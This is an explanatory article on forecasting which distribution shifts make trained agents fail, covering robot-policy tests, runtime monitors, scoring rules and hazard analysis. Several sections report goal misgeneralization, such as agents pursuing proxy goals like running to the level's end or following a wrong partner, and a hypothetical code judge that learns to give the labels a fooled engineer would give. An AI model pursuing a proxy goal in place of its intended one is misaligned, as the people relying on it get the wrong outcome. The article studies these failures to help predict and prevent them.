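# Predicting Which Distribution Shifts Will Break a Trained Agent

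## What it means for a shift to break a trained agent

A trained agent is a system that has learned, from examples or from practice, how to act on what it observes, and whose users judge it by the outcome. Examples include robot controllers, game players and language models that use software tools. An agent learns in a limited range of situations and then has to work in others. Researchers call the difference between the two a distribution shift, and they call the later situations out of distribution. Many shifts do no harm, but a few cause an agent that had worked well to fail, and it is often hard to predict which ones will.

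*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot model called GR00T N1.5 on four chores in a simulated kitchen: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. GR00T N1.5 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. With nothing changed, it succeeded 73.8% of the time. The study then reran the same episodes, with the same starting layout and random seed, changing one thing at a time. Dimming the lights to 40% of their normal intensity lowered success by 2.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Starting the robot's base about ten centimetres and ten degrees out of place lowered it by 26.3 points. Heavy blur on the camera images reduced success to zero.

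The effect of camera angle is less obvious than that of blur, which an engineer might have guessed. Turning the outside camera by up to two degrees made no net difference, while turning it by up to six lowered the success rate by 18.8 points and turning it by up to ten lowered it by 13.8. The two larger turns differ by only four episodes out of 80, which is weak evidence that a bigger turn does less damage, but it is a reason not to assume that damage grows smoothly with the size of the change. Even the two-degree turn changed the outcome of eight episodes, four for the worse and four for the better. These results come from one model in simulation. Wang and colleagues also tested two others, but those succeeded in only one and two of 40 attempts under normal conditions, so their success rates could hardly fall.

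An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. Nominal conditions are conditions like those of training, and a factor is one nameable thing that can change, such as the lighting, the height of a table or the wording of an instruction. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) assigns a policy one expected reward between 0 and 1 under nominal conditions and another after a factor changes. The difference is the harm that the factor does. A shift breaks the agent if it pushes the success rate below a minimum or the rate of harmful behaviour above a maximum. Whoever runs the test has to fix these limits beforehand. If the minimum success rate is 50%, the displaced base breaks the kitchen robot, which ends at 47.5%, but the six-degree camera turn does not, since the robot still succeeds 55% of the time. If the minimum is 60%, both shifts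 break it.

### Four kinds of shift

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) groups factors as visual, semantic or behavioural, which is a good way to organize a test. For a forecast, it is more useful to ask why a policy would fail, and there are four answers in the literature.

A shift may give the policy inputs unlike any it has met. Blur, for example, changes the images but not the correct movement. How much this lowers performance depends on the policy as well as the change. In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026), robot policies kept 90–100% success through new shadows, new colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in light intensity, though they needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. But *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues,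 2026) lists a drop from 76.5% to 8.1% success for OpenVLA when the lighting changes. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, drops from 95.3% to 76.8% on the same test.

The relation between inputs and right answers may change while the inputs stay familiar. The clearest treatment of this concerns prediction models, not agents. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) took a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model finds hard to classify, or people with the same demographics may be employed at different rates in the two states. To separate these explanations, the method starts with the model's average error on West Virginians and reweights that sample toward the kinds of people who are common in both states.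 It then keeps those people fixed and swaps in Maryland's employment pattern, which isolates the effect of the changed relation. Last, it moves to Maryland's full population, including kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. The changes in error at the three steps add up to the total change in error between the states. An agent would have the same problem if a warehouse swapped the meanings of its red and blue parcel labels, because the parcels would look familiar but the robot would sort every one wrongly.

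A shift can also change the dynamics, so that the same action has a different effect. In the simulated tests of *RoboAda* (2026), objects looked the same but became heavier, and the success rate of a model called Cosmos Policy fell from 98.8% to 58.0% at 100 times the normal mass and to 36.8% at 200 times. In *PhyDEX* (2026), a real robot arm handled three cubes that could not be told apart in a photograph: one uniform, one with a metal insert near a corner, and one hollow, which the experimenters paired with slippery tape on the gripper. GR00T N1.7, which relies on vision, succeeded 16%, 12% and 4% of the time, respectively. Its success rate started so low that these results show little about the effect of the shift. The results for ForceVLA, a model that also senses force, are more informative because its success rate started higher, at 58%, and dropped to 40% with the hollow cube and slippery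 tape.

Finally, a cue that accompanied the goal throughout training may no longer do so after a shift. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end. A maze agent they trained to find cheese that was always in one corner did much the same. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which an agent is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn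 to give the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both rules are optimal in training, but they produce different labels for code that fools the engineer.

The four kinds overlap. A coin in an odd place is also a new input, and a real deployment can change several things at once.

### Losing the skill and losing the goal

How the agent behaves after the shift matters as well as why it failed. It may stop acting competently, which is a capability failure, or it may competently pursue something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization.

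*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that broke in two different ways under two shifts. The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the new bot and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

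The older definition of goal misgeneralization, from Langosco and colleagues, counts cases where the intended reward is low and the agent's path is more probable for something maximizing a reward than for an unoptimized mechanism. The newer definition, from Shah and colleagues, also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They test this, provisionally, by asking whether a little further tuning would make the agent do the task well. An agent that purposefully does the wrong thing because it can no longer do the intended task is therefore a goal failure under the older definition and a capability failure under the newer one.

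Both kinds of failure lower the success rate, so telling them apart requires also measuring how well the agent does at the suspected wrong goal. Kim and colleagues trained a robot policy in simulation on one group of tasks that it saw only from the left and another that it saw only from the right, and then swapped the views. Success on the commanded task was zero, but the policy scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 for doing the task that belonged to the view, so it was not simply confused by the camera change. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found the same behavior in a physical arm, with a score of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, the score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a similar check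 in simple games, measuring the return on a proxy goal that was never used in training.

Language models can fail in this way too. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the values of an expression's two unknowns and then evaluates it. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned the goal of asking at least one question first.

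Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one risks only accidents. The sphere game is a small example. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but the agent that followed its partner scored well below zero. Incompetence can still cause real problems outside a game, as when a stalled car blocks traffic. But a forecast that gives only the expected success rate doesn't tell its reader which kind of failure to expect.

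To predict a capability failure, a forecaster asks whether training covered anything close enough to the new situation, while predicting a wrong goal requires asking what else earned reward in training. Langosco and colleagues say an agent can learn a wrong goal only if training is varied enough to produce robust skill and some proxy tracks the intended goal in training but separates from it later. These conditions don't guarantee that the agent will adopt the proxy, and small changes in training can matter a great deal. For example, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. Brown and Young (2026) offer forecasters some encouragement in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they predict an agent's later goals from its training history. In their toy environments, a single score for each object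 was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though training had not required the agents to be that consistent.

### Three things to predict

Majumdar and colleagues pose two forecasting problems. The first is to rank a given list of factors by how much each harms the policy's performance, and the second is to predict how well the policy will perform under each. A third, harder problem is to identify a harmful factor that isn't on the list.

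Ranking the shifts is the easiest prediction because it needs no numbers, and a rough ranking can carry over from one agent to another. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six robot models across six types of change, and five of the models did worst when either the camera or the robot itself changed. A forecaster who ranked those two changes highest for every model would have been mostly right about which changes hurt most. But the size of the effect varied between models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell to 40.22% success under camera changes, while the model with the smallest overall drop still managed 70.63% in its worst condition. The ranking alone is enough to choose which training data to collect next, but deciding whether the robot is fit for use also requires knowing the size of the drop.

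Both tasks take the list of factors as given. In the formal problem that Majumdar and colleagues set, the testers choose the factors. For their own study, Majumdar and colleagues chose twelve, including table height, which harmed performance far more than a person standing nearby. If they had left out table height, an otherwise perfect forecast would have missed its effect.

A list can also fail when a condition on it occurs on a larger scale than its designers planned for. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo wrote in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage set off so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the slow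 responses added to the congestion. Cars froze and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Each car faced a situation that its designers had foreseen, but the company seems not to have planned for an outage on that scale, with hundreds of blocks of signals dark at once.

### Forecasts and alarms

A forecast is made before deployment, whereas a runtime monitor tracks the agent during deployment and raises an alarm when failure looks near. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) counts such monitors among the mechanisms that operate around a policy in use. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the robot's recent observations depart from those of successful runs and how uncertain the policy is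 about its next actions. It raises an alarm only if both stay high over a short window. Policies often cope with things they have not seen, so unfamiliar observations alone would set off too many false alarms.

Predicting failures and raising an alarm during a task can involve similar techniques. Majumdar and colleagues also measure how unusual an observation is, but they do so on images edited to show conditions the robot has yet to meet. An alarm can stop a robot in the middle of a task if somebody or something is free to respond, which may not be the case when too many requests for help arrive together, as in the San Francisco backlog. But an alarm comes too late to help decide where to deploy the robot, which of two policies to choose or what further data to collect. Those decisions require predicting beforehand which shifts will break the agent.

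Testing a policy under every possible shift, instead of predicting which ones will break it, is impractical. Majumdar and colleagues needed more than 500 trials on a real robot to test two policies under twelve changed conditions, and they changed only one thing at a time. Their factors were three colours of lighting, three of table background, four distracting objects, a person and the table height. With at most one lighting colour and one background colour at a time, those make 1,024 combinations, or more than 20,000 trials per policy at twenty trials each. Some failures are also too dangerous to stage, such as those of taxis in a city-wide blackout. Römer and colleagues point out that producing examples of failure would often endanger the robot and its surroundings.

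## Writing a forecast that can be scored

A usable forecast specifies the agent, the change and its size, the result that would count as breaking, and the number of trials. For example, a forecast might read, "There is a 70% chance that checkpoint 41 of the cup-stacking policy will succeed in fewer than 10 of 20 trials when the table is 5 cm higher than in training." A warning that a robot "may struggle in poor light" is hard to score because almost any result would fit it.

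### Fixing the question

Vaccaro (2026), *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, provides a template for studies of how language models behave, and most of it also suits shift forecasts. Researchers using it record the exact model version (gpt-4-0125-preview, for instance, not just GPT-4), the full prompts, the sampling settings and the limit on retries. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. The models showed strong anchoring in some versions, none in others and the reverse effect in still others.

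For a robot, the version includes how often the policy issues commands and how many past observations it receives, since changing either one changes the system under test (*Physical AI*, 2026). A retrained copy is also a new agent. The confidence intervals in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) account for random variation in testing but not in training.

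The factor needs a size, such as "lights at 40% of normal intensity", and a test that holds everything else constant. Such a test is easy in a deterministic simulator, because testers can rerun the same random seeds with and without the shift, as in the kitchen tests and in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024). On a physical robot, experimenters can only approximate it, for example by overlaying a reference image on the camera view to guide them in putting every object back in its place.

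The success measure needs careful definition because observers can disagree about the same run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall three of them watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, set the cup on the table and tip it over. Two thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. They advise writing the criterion in detail beforehand and having someone other than its writer judge the runs. The same document should also specify whether a success rate exactly at the threshold counts as a break, and how to treat trials that crash for unrelated reasons.

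### Recording the forecast before the result

People who know how a test came out tend to think they would have predicted it. *Reproducibility* (2025) links this hindsight bias to "postdiction", in which a researcher forms a hypothesis after seeing the data and then presents it as a prediction. The remedy is to record the probabilities before the test, in a form that nobody can edit without detection. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers saved their predictions to a file and logged its time and its SHA-256 hash, which changes if anyone alters the text. A hash doesn't show when the text was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) says that the only record of its freeze time is in a private repository. Vaccaro recommends a public registry, which supplies an independent date.

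A dated record does not show that nobody ran the test first, which may take only seconds and cost cents with a language model. Vaccaro's template therefore includes the history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher could lie about both, but would be taking a greater risk. After the test, it helps to list forecasts that nobody can score separately. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable prediction as passed or failed.

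Some forecasters will have already heard the results. When TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to post percentages about the maze agent before its results came out, one disclosed having already chatted with the team about them and tried to answer as if that had not happened. Nobody can check whether this works, so such forecasts belong in a separate tally. Language models may also have seen the results, which is harder to detect. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), GPT-4 forecast events from after its stated training cutoff, but dynomight could not verify that no later news had leaked into its training. Such leakage is easier to control when an experiment's results are still unpublished.

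### Four scores

Mean absolute error is a suitable score for forecasts of how well a policy will perform. It is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured success rates. If a forecaster predicts 60% and 40% for two shifts and the policy achieves 50% and 45%, the errors are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is 7.5 percentage points.

Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings, is the usual way to score a ranking of shifts by harm. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of shifts and d is the difference between a shift's predicted and actual rank. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for random ones. Because it uses only ranks, it doesn't penalize a forecaster who predicts every drop 20 points too high. It also penalizes swapping two neighbouring shifts equally whether their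 effects are nearly equal or far apart, so some roboticists use a rank-violation measure that accounts for the size of the gap.

The Brier score and log loss can score probability forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a shift will break the agent. The outcome x is 1 if the agent breaks and 0 if it does not, and p is the forecast probability that it breaks. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)². Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both. The original formula in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so its values for yes-or-no events are twice those given here.

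Scoring probabilities by absolute error encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that a shift has a 70% chance of breaking the agent. Reporting 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the expected scores are 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can expect to do no better than by reporting what they believe. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that the Brier score and log loss are proper and absolute error is not.

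### One forecaster, two verdicts

Suppose a forecaster gives four shifts probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 of breaking an agent, and the first and third do.

| Shift | Forecast | Result | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | breaks | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.7 | does not break | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 3 | 0.3 | breaks | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 4 | 0.2 | does not break | 0.04 | 0.223 |
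| Average | | | 0.2575 | 0.684 |
| Always saying 50% | | | 0.25 | 0.693 |

By the Brier score, the forecaster did slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time. By log loss, the forecaster did slightly better.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains such disagreements through the decisions people make with forecasts. For example, an engineer might take a precaution whenever the probability of a break exceeds some cutoff. The cutoff is low if precautions are a small burden compared with failures, and high if they are a large one. Both scores add up the harm from the resulting mistakes over every possible cutoff. The Brier score gives all cutoffs equal weight, while log loss weights a cutoff c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a cutoff of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.9.

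In the example, an engineer with a cutoff of 0.8 who used the forecaster's numbers would correctly guard against only the first shift, while one who used a constant 50% would guard against nothing. At a cutoff of 0.6, the forecaster's numbers would also lead the engineer to guard needlessly against the second shift, and the loss from that outweighs the benefit of guarding against the first. The forecaster's numbers lead to better decisions than a constant 50% at cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9, and to worse ones between 0.3 and 0.7. Log loss puts more weight on the outer ranges, just enough to reverse the ranking.

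The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters much more for serious failures that forecasters think unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives a shift a 1% chance of breaking the agent, another gives it 0.01%, and it breaks. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. With log loss, a single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the whole average infinite, so testers who use it should forbid those two answers. Testers should also name their main score in advance so that they can't later pick whichever one favours them.

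### Noise in the outcome

A measured success rate is uncertain. If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 trials and a true rate of 50%, that is about 11 percentage points. Comparing shifted with nominal performance involves two noisy measurements. With 20 trials in each condition and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so a ten-point drop could easily be luck. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates that even a 20-point gap is not statistically distinguishable at 20 trials each. *Physical AI* estimates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

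Most tests are far smaller. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 reported how many trials they had run. Among the papers that gave a count for each condition, the most common count was ten. If an agent succeeds in five of ten trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 24% to 76% (*LLMs as MDP Designers*, 2026).

Noise also affects the verdict on whether a shift broke the agent. Suppose an agent counts as broken if it succeeds in fewer than 50% of 20 trials. An agent whose true success rate is 60% will be judged broken about 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 40% will pass about 24% of the time. With 100 trials, both error rates drop below 3%. A forecaster should therefore predict the result of the planned test, not the agent's true ability. Someone who knew the true rate was 60% should forecast a 13% chance of a break in the 20-trial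 test. If the true rate were 50%, a forecaster who knew it would still miss the rate measured in 20 trials by about nine percentage points on average.

Abuelsamen recommends 40 trials per factor for a rough ranking of shifts, and 101 trials with the shift and 101 without it to claim that a particular factor hurts the agent. These numbers come from power calculations, and nobody has yet run the full protocol on a robot hand. Grading partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. In one comparison Abuelsamen cites, 18 graded trials established a gap that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish.

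More trials per shift do not make up for a small number of shifts. The four forecasts in the example are too few to tell whether the forecaster has skill. If the third shift had not broken the agent, the forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.1575 instead of 0.2575, well below the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score.

### Baselines to beat

Always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline when most shifts are harmless. If one shift in five breaks the agent, someone who forecasts 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50 without knowing anything about any particular shift. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 would do better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than always forecasting 20%. The usual way to summarize this comparison is the skill score, 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B₀ is the baseline's. It is 1 for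 perfect forecasts, 0 for a tie and negative for a forecaster who does worse than the baseline. In the four-shift example it is −0.03.

The base rate should come from earlier tests, because nobody knows in advance how many of the new shifts will be harmful. Brier's example shows that a rough estimate can be good enough. It rained on three of ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here. If past weather had suggested 20% instead, that constant forecast would have scored 0.22.

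The natural baseline for predicted success rates is "no change from nominal", which is like the weather forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today, known as persistence. For the six changes to the kitchen robot described earlier, this baseline would have been right about the two-degree camera turn and off by 22.5 points on average. It doesn't work for rankings because it predicts the same result for every shift. A ranking taken from another agent is a better baseline for those.

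In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained language models toward one trait and measured the change in others, which they call spillover. They use a related baseline, "drift", which predicts the change in a trait by averaging the changes that training toward all the other traits produced in it. A forecaster who cannot beat this baseline may know which traits change easily, but has not shown that they know which kind of training changes them. Results from the three models had a rank correlation of about 0.69 with one another, which is a more realistic standard than a perfect correlation of 1 for a forecast that does not distinguish between models.

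Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same situations. A team that listed twelve trivial changes and gave each a 1% chance of breaking the agent would get an excellent Brier score but learn almost nothing.

### Harmful shifts missing from the list

Kress-Gazit and colleagues encountered a shift that few people would have listed. Their shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions, but after the lab was reorganized, it failed all eight trials from the same positions. They suspected a distribution shift but did not say which change was responsible. They noticed the problem because they had recorded the starting positions and could repeat them, so it is worth rerunning the nominal test occasionally.

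None of the four scores would reflect such an omission. Treating every unlisted shift as a forecast of zero would not solve this, because there are endless harmless shifts that nobody listed, and including them would push any average toward a perfect score. It is better to count omissions separately. Testers can log failures from broader trials and early use, identify the factor that caused each one, and apply the same threshold for a break as in the original test. If four listed factors and two unlisted ones broke the agent, the list included four of the six factors that mattered.

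That fraction depends on how hard people looked, so the plan should fix the number of runs or the length of the search. It should also say how to count a listed factor that causes harm at a size the list didn't include, as dark traffic signals did in San Francisco. A forecaster can also give a probability that unlisted factors will matter, such as a 30% chance that one will break the agent within its first 500 runs. The Brier score applies to that forecast too.

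## Listing the shifts that might matter

A shift has to be listed before anyone can forecast its effect. Safety engineers have long made such lists by going through a system part by part and asking what could differ from the plan. Researchers have also worked out likely failures from a model's training task, or looked for signs of them inside its neural network. Algorithms can search for harmful conditions too, but people usually have to name the factors to vary. Most of the evidence on these approaches comes from image software and language models, not agents. It shows more clearly whether listed shifts do harm than how many harmful shifts a list leaves out.

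### Hazard analysis

HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, began in the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes how a team divides a system into nodes, each with its own function, and lists each node's attributes. The team then combines the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of" and discusses what each combination would mean. For a valve, combining "more" with "flow" suggests too much flow. The guide words prompt people to consider conditions they would otherwise skip, even though the words themselves contain no knowledge of the system.

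In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It senses obstacles with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a single neural network flies the whole mission. A HAZOP of this drone might include the following entries.

| Guide word | Attribute | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| No | GPS signal | The drone gets no position fix under the trees |
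| More | Wind speed | The wind is stronger than in training |
| As well as | Obstacle | Several trees stand where training had one |
| Part of | Lidar view | Dirt covers part of the sensor |
| Late | Motor response | The motors react after a delay |
| Other than | Obstacle | The drone meets another aircraft instead of a tree |

Senczyszyn and colleagues used a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which attributes accidents to failures to control a system as well as to broken parts. It starts with the losses to prevent, which for the drone were injury, property damage, a wrecked drone and a failed delivery. The team then listed hazardous states that could lead to those losses, such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The next step is normally to diagram which component controls which, but the drone's policy has no separate components, so the team divided the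 mission into phases instead: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

For each phase, the analysts asked how the drone's actions could cause harm. During obstacle avoidance, it might fail to swerve for a tree, swerve when nothing was there, or swerve too late or too little. They then looked for conditions that would produce these errors and flew the drone 20 times in each. It got past a single tree all 20 times in still air, 19 times in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 11 times at 9 metres per second and 8 times at 18 metres per second. The analysts attributed most of the failures at 9 metres per second to swerving by the wrong amount.

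The last step is to turn such findings into safety requirements. Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the drone safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in training. That limit is uncertain, because 19 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%. They also added windy stages to the training but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

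The analysis had named wind as a danger, and wind did make the drone fail, but most people would have listed wind anyway. A less obvious finding was that even with one tree and no wind, when every flight succeeded, the drone broke the distance limit by coming within 0.25 metres of the tree. A list containing only changes in the surroundings would have missed this, because the surroundings had not changed. The plan also included fog, sensor noise and delayed motors, but the reported results cover only wind and obstacles.

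*CV-HAZOP*, a much larger study by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, measured how well a HAZOP list matched real difficulties in computer vision. The team divided an imaging system into seven parts, from the light source to the algorithm, and described them with 52 parameters. They applied 17 guide words to each parameter, including additions such as "where else" and "faster". Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 entries. Six experts judged 289 of these relevant to stereo vision, which estimates depth from two camera images. Three popular test datasets contained 34, 57 and 76 of the 289 hazards, so even the best covered about a quarter of them.

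To check that the listed hazards did harm, the evaluators outlined areas of the test images that contained them, such as reflections or surfaces without texture. Six stereo programs made errors 1.05 to 2.23 times as often in those areas as across the whole images. The size of the areas did not explain the difference, because randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole images. The experts had therefore identified places where the programs would do badly. However, the evaluators had to mark each hazard only once per dataset, so they may have chosen the clearest examples, and the programs were conventional algorithms, not trained agents.

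Zendel and colleagues (2018), in *WildDash*, applied the approach to road scenes, labelling the hazards in each image to measure an algorithm's robustness to each one. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) later found that such hazards lowered the output quality of software that labels every pixel and object in a scene. The WildDash benchmark's measure of these effects tends to make a harmless hazard look slightly harmful. It divides the lower of the scores on mildly and severely affected images by the higher of the scores on unaffected and mildly affected ones, subtracts 1, and sets any gain to zero. If an algorithm scores 60% without blur, 61% with mild blur and 59% with severe blur, the formula gives a loss of 3%, even though the differences could be noise.

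Neither the drone study nor *CV-HAZOP* counted the failures its list missed, so they don't show what share of harmful shifts hazard analysis catches. One reason to expect gaps is that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is also no systematic way to adapt the guide words, so the result depends heavily on the analysts. Hazard analysis is also likely to miss combinations, because a team that needs a year for 884 single deviations cannot discuss the roughly 390,000 pairs of them.

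Hazard analysis also tends not to look inside a learned policy. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier applications and found that in all of them the smallest unit of analysis was an entire component. But a learned component may fail because of its architecture, its training or its data. An analyst who never asks how the policy learned to avoid trees has little reason to suspect that it relies on their shadows, for example.

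### Reasoning from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started instead from how models are trained. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that this would affect the models even on tasks unrelated to predicting text, including tasks with exactly one right answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as computational-level analysis, which means identifying the problem a system has to solve before studying how it solves it.

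McCoy and colleagues' main example was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it means moving every letter back by that number. The procedure is the same for any number and any message, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other. The researchers predicted that a language model would do worse when the task is rare on the internet, when the correct answer is improbable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable.

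The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, which is the same as finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text. The first term is therefore zero for every other message, and the second, which is how common the message is as ordinary text, should not matter. But a trained network's estimates are imperfect, so its estimate of the first term stays above zero for some wrong messages. Suppose that estimate is 100 times higher for the correct message than for a similar wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common. The wrong message then comes out ten times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it computed these two terms, not that it actually does.

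The input's probability matters because a model will have seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit", so it may have learned the first more reliably. McCoy and colleagues predicted a weaker effect for input probability because they expected it to matter only in tasks that depend on experience with particular inputs.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary the answer's probability, it used 100 sentences from a news site, a second set with some words replaced by unlikely ones of the same length, and a third, still less probable set made by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse the order of words, it scored 97% on probable answers and 53% on improbable ones. Both models also did much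 better with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, which puzzle forums use to hide spoilers, than with a shift of two, which is about 60 times rarer online. The input's probability had a weaker effect, as predicted. When encoding messages, GPT-4 scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

The errors also fit the argument. When asked to decode a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning, GPT-4 produced a fluent but incorrect sentence: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

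All of these forecasts predict which version of a task will be harder, not whether a model will fail at it. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks difficult enough to produce errors. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. The model did much better than earlier ones on many of the tasks but still showed the same qualitative patterns, so the predicted order held despite a change in training that greatly altered the scores. Since o1 dates from 2024, this does not establish how large the effects are in current models.

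These tests covered single answers, not agents taking a series of actions. For an agent that uses software, the argument is still a reason to list a shift to file names or account codes that closely resemble more common ones. It is not a reason to list a slow network or a missing tool, which have little to do with the probability of text. McCoy and colleagues also left aside the later stage of training in which developers tune models to follow instructions, so their argument doesn't cover anything that stage causes.

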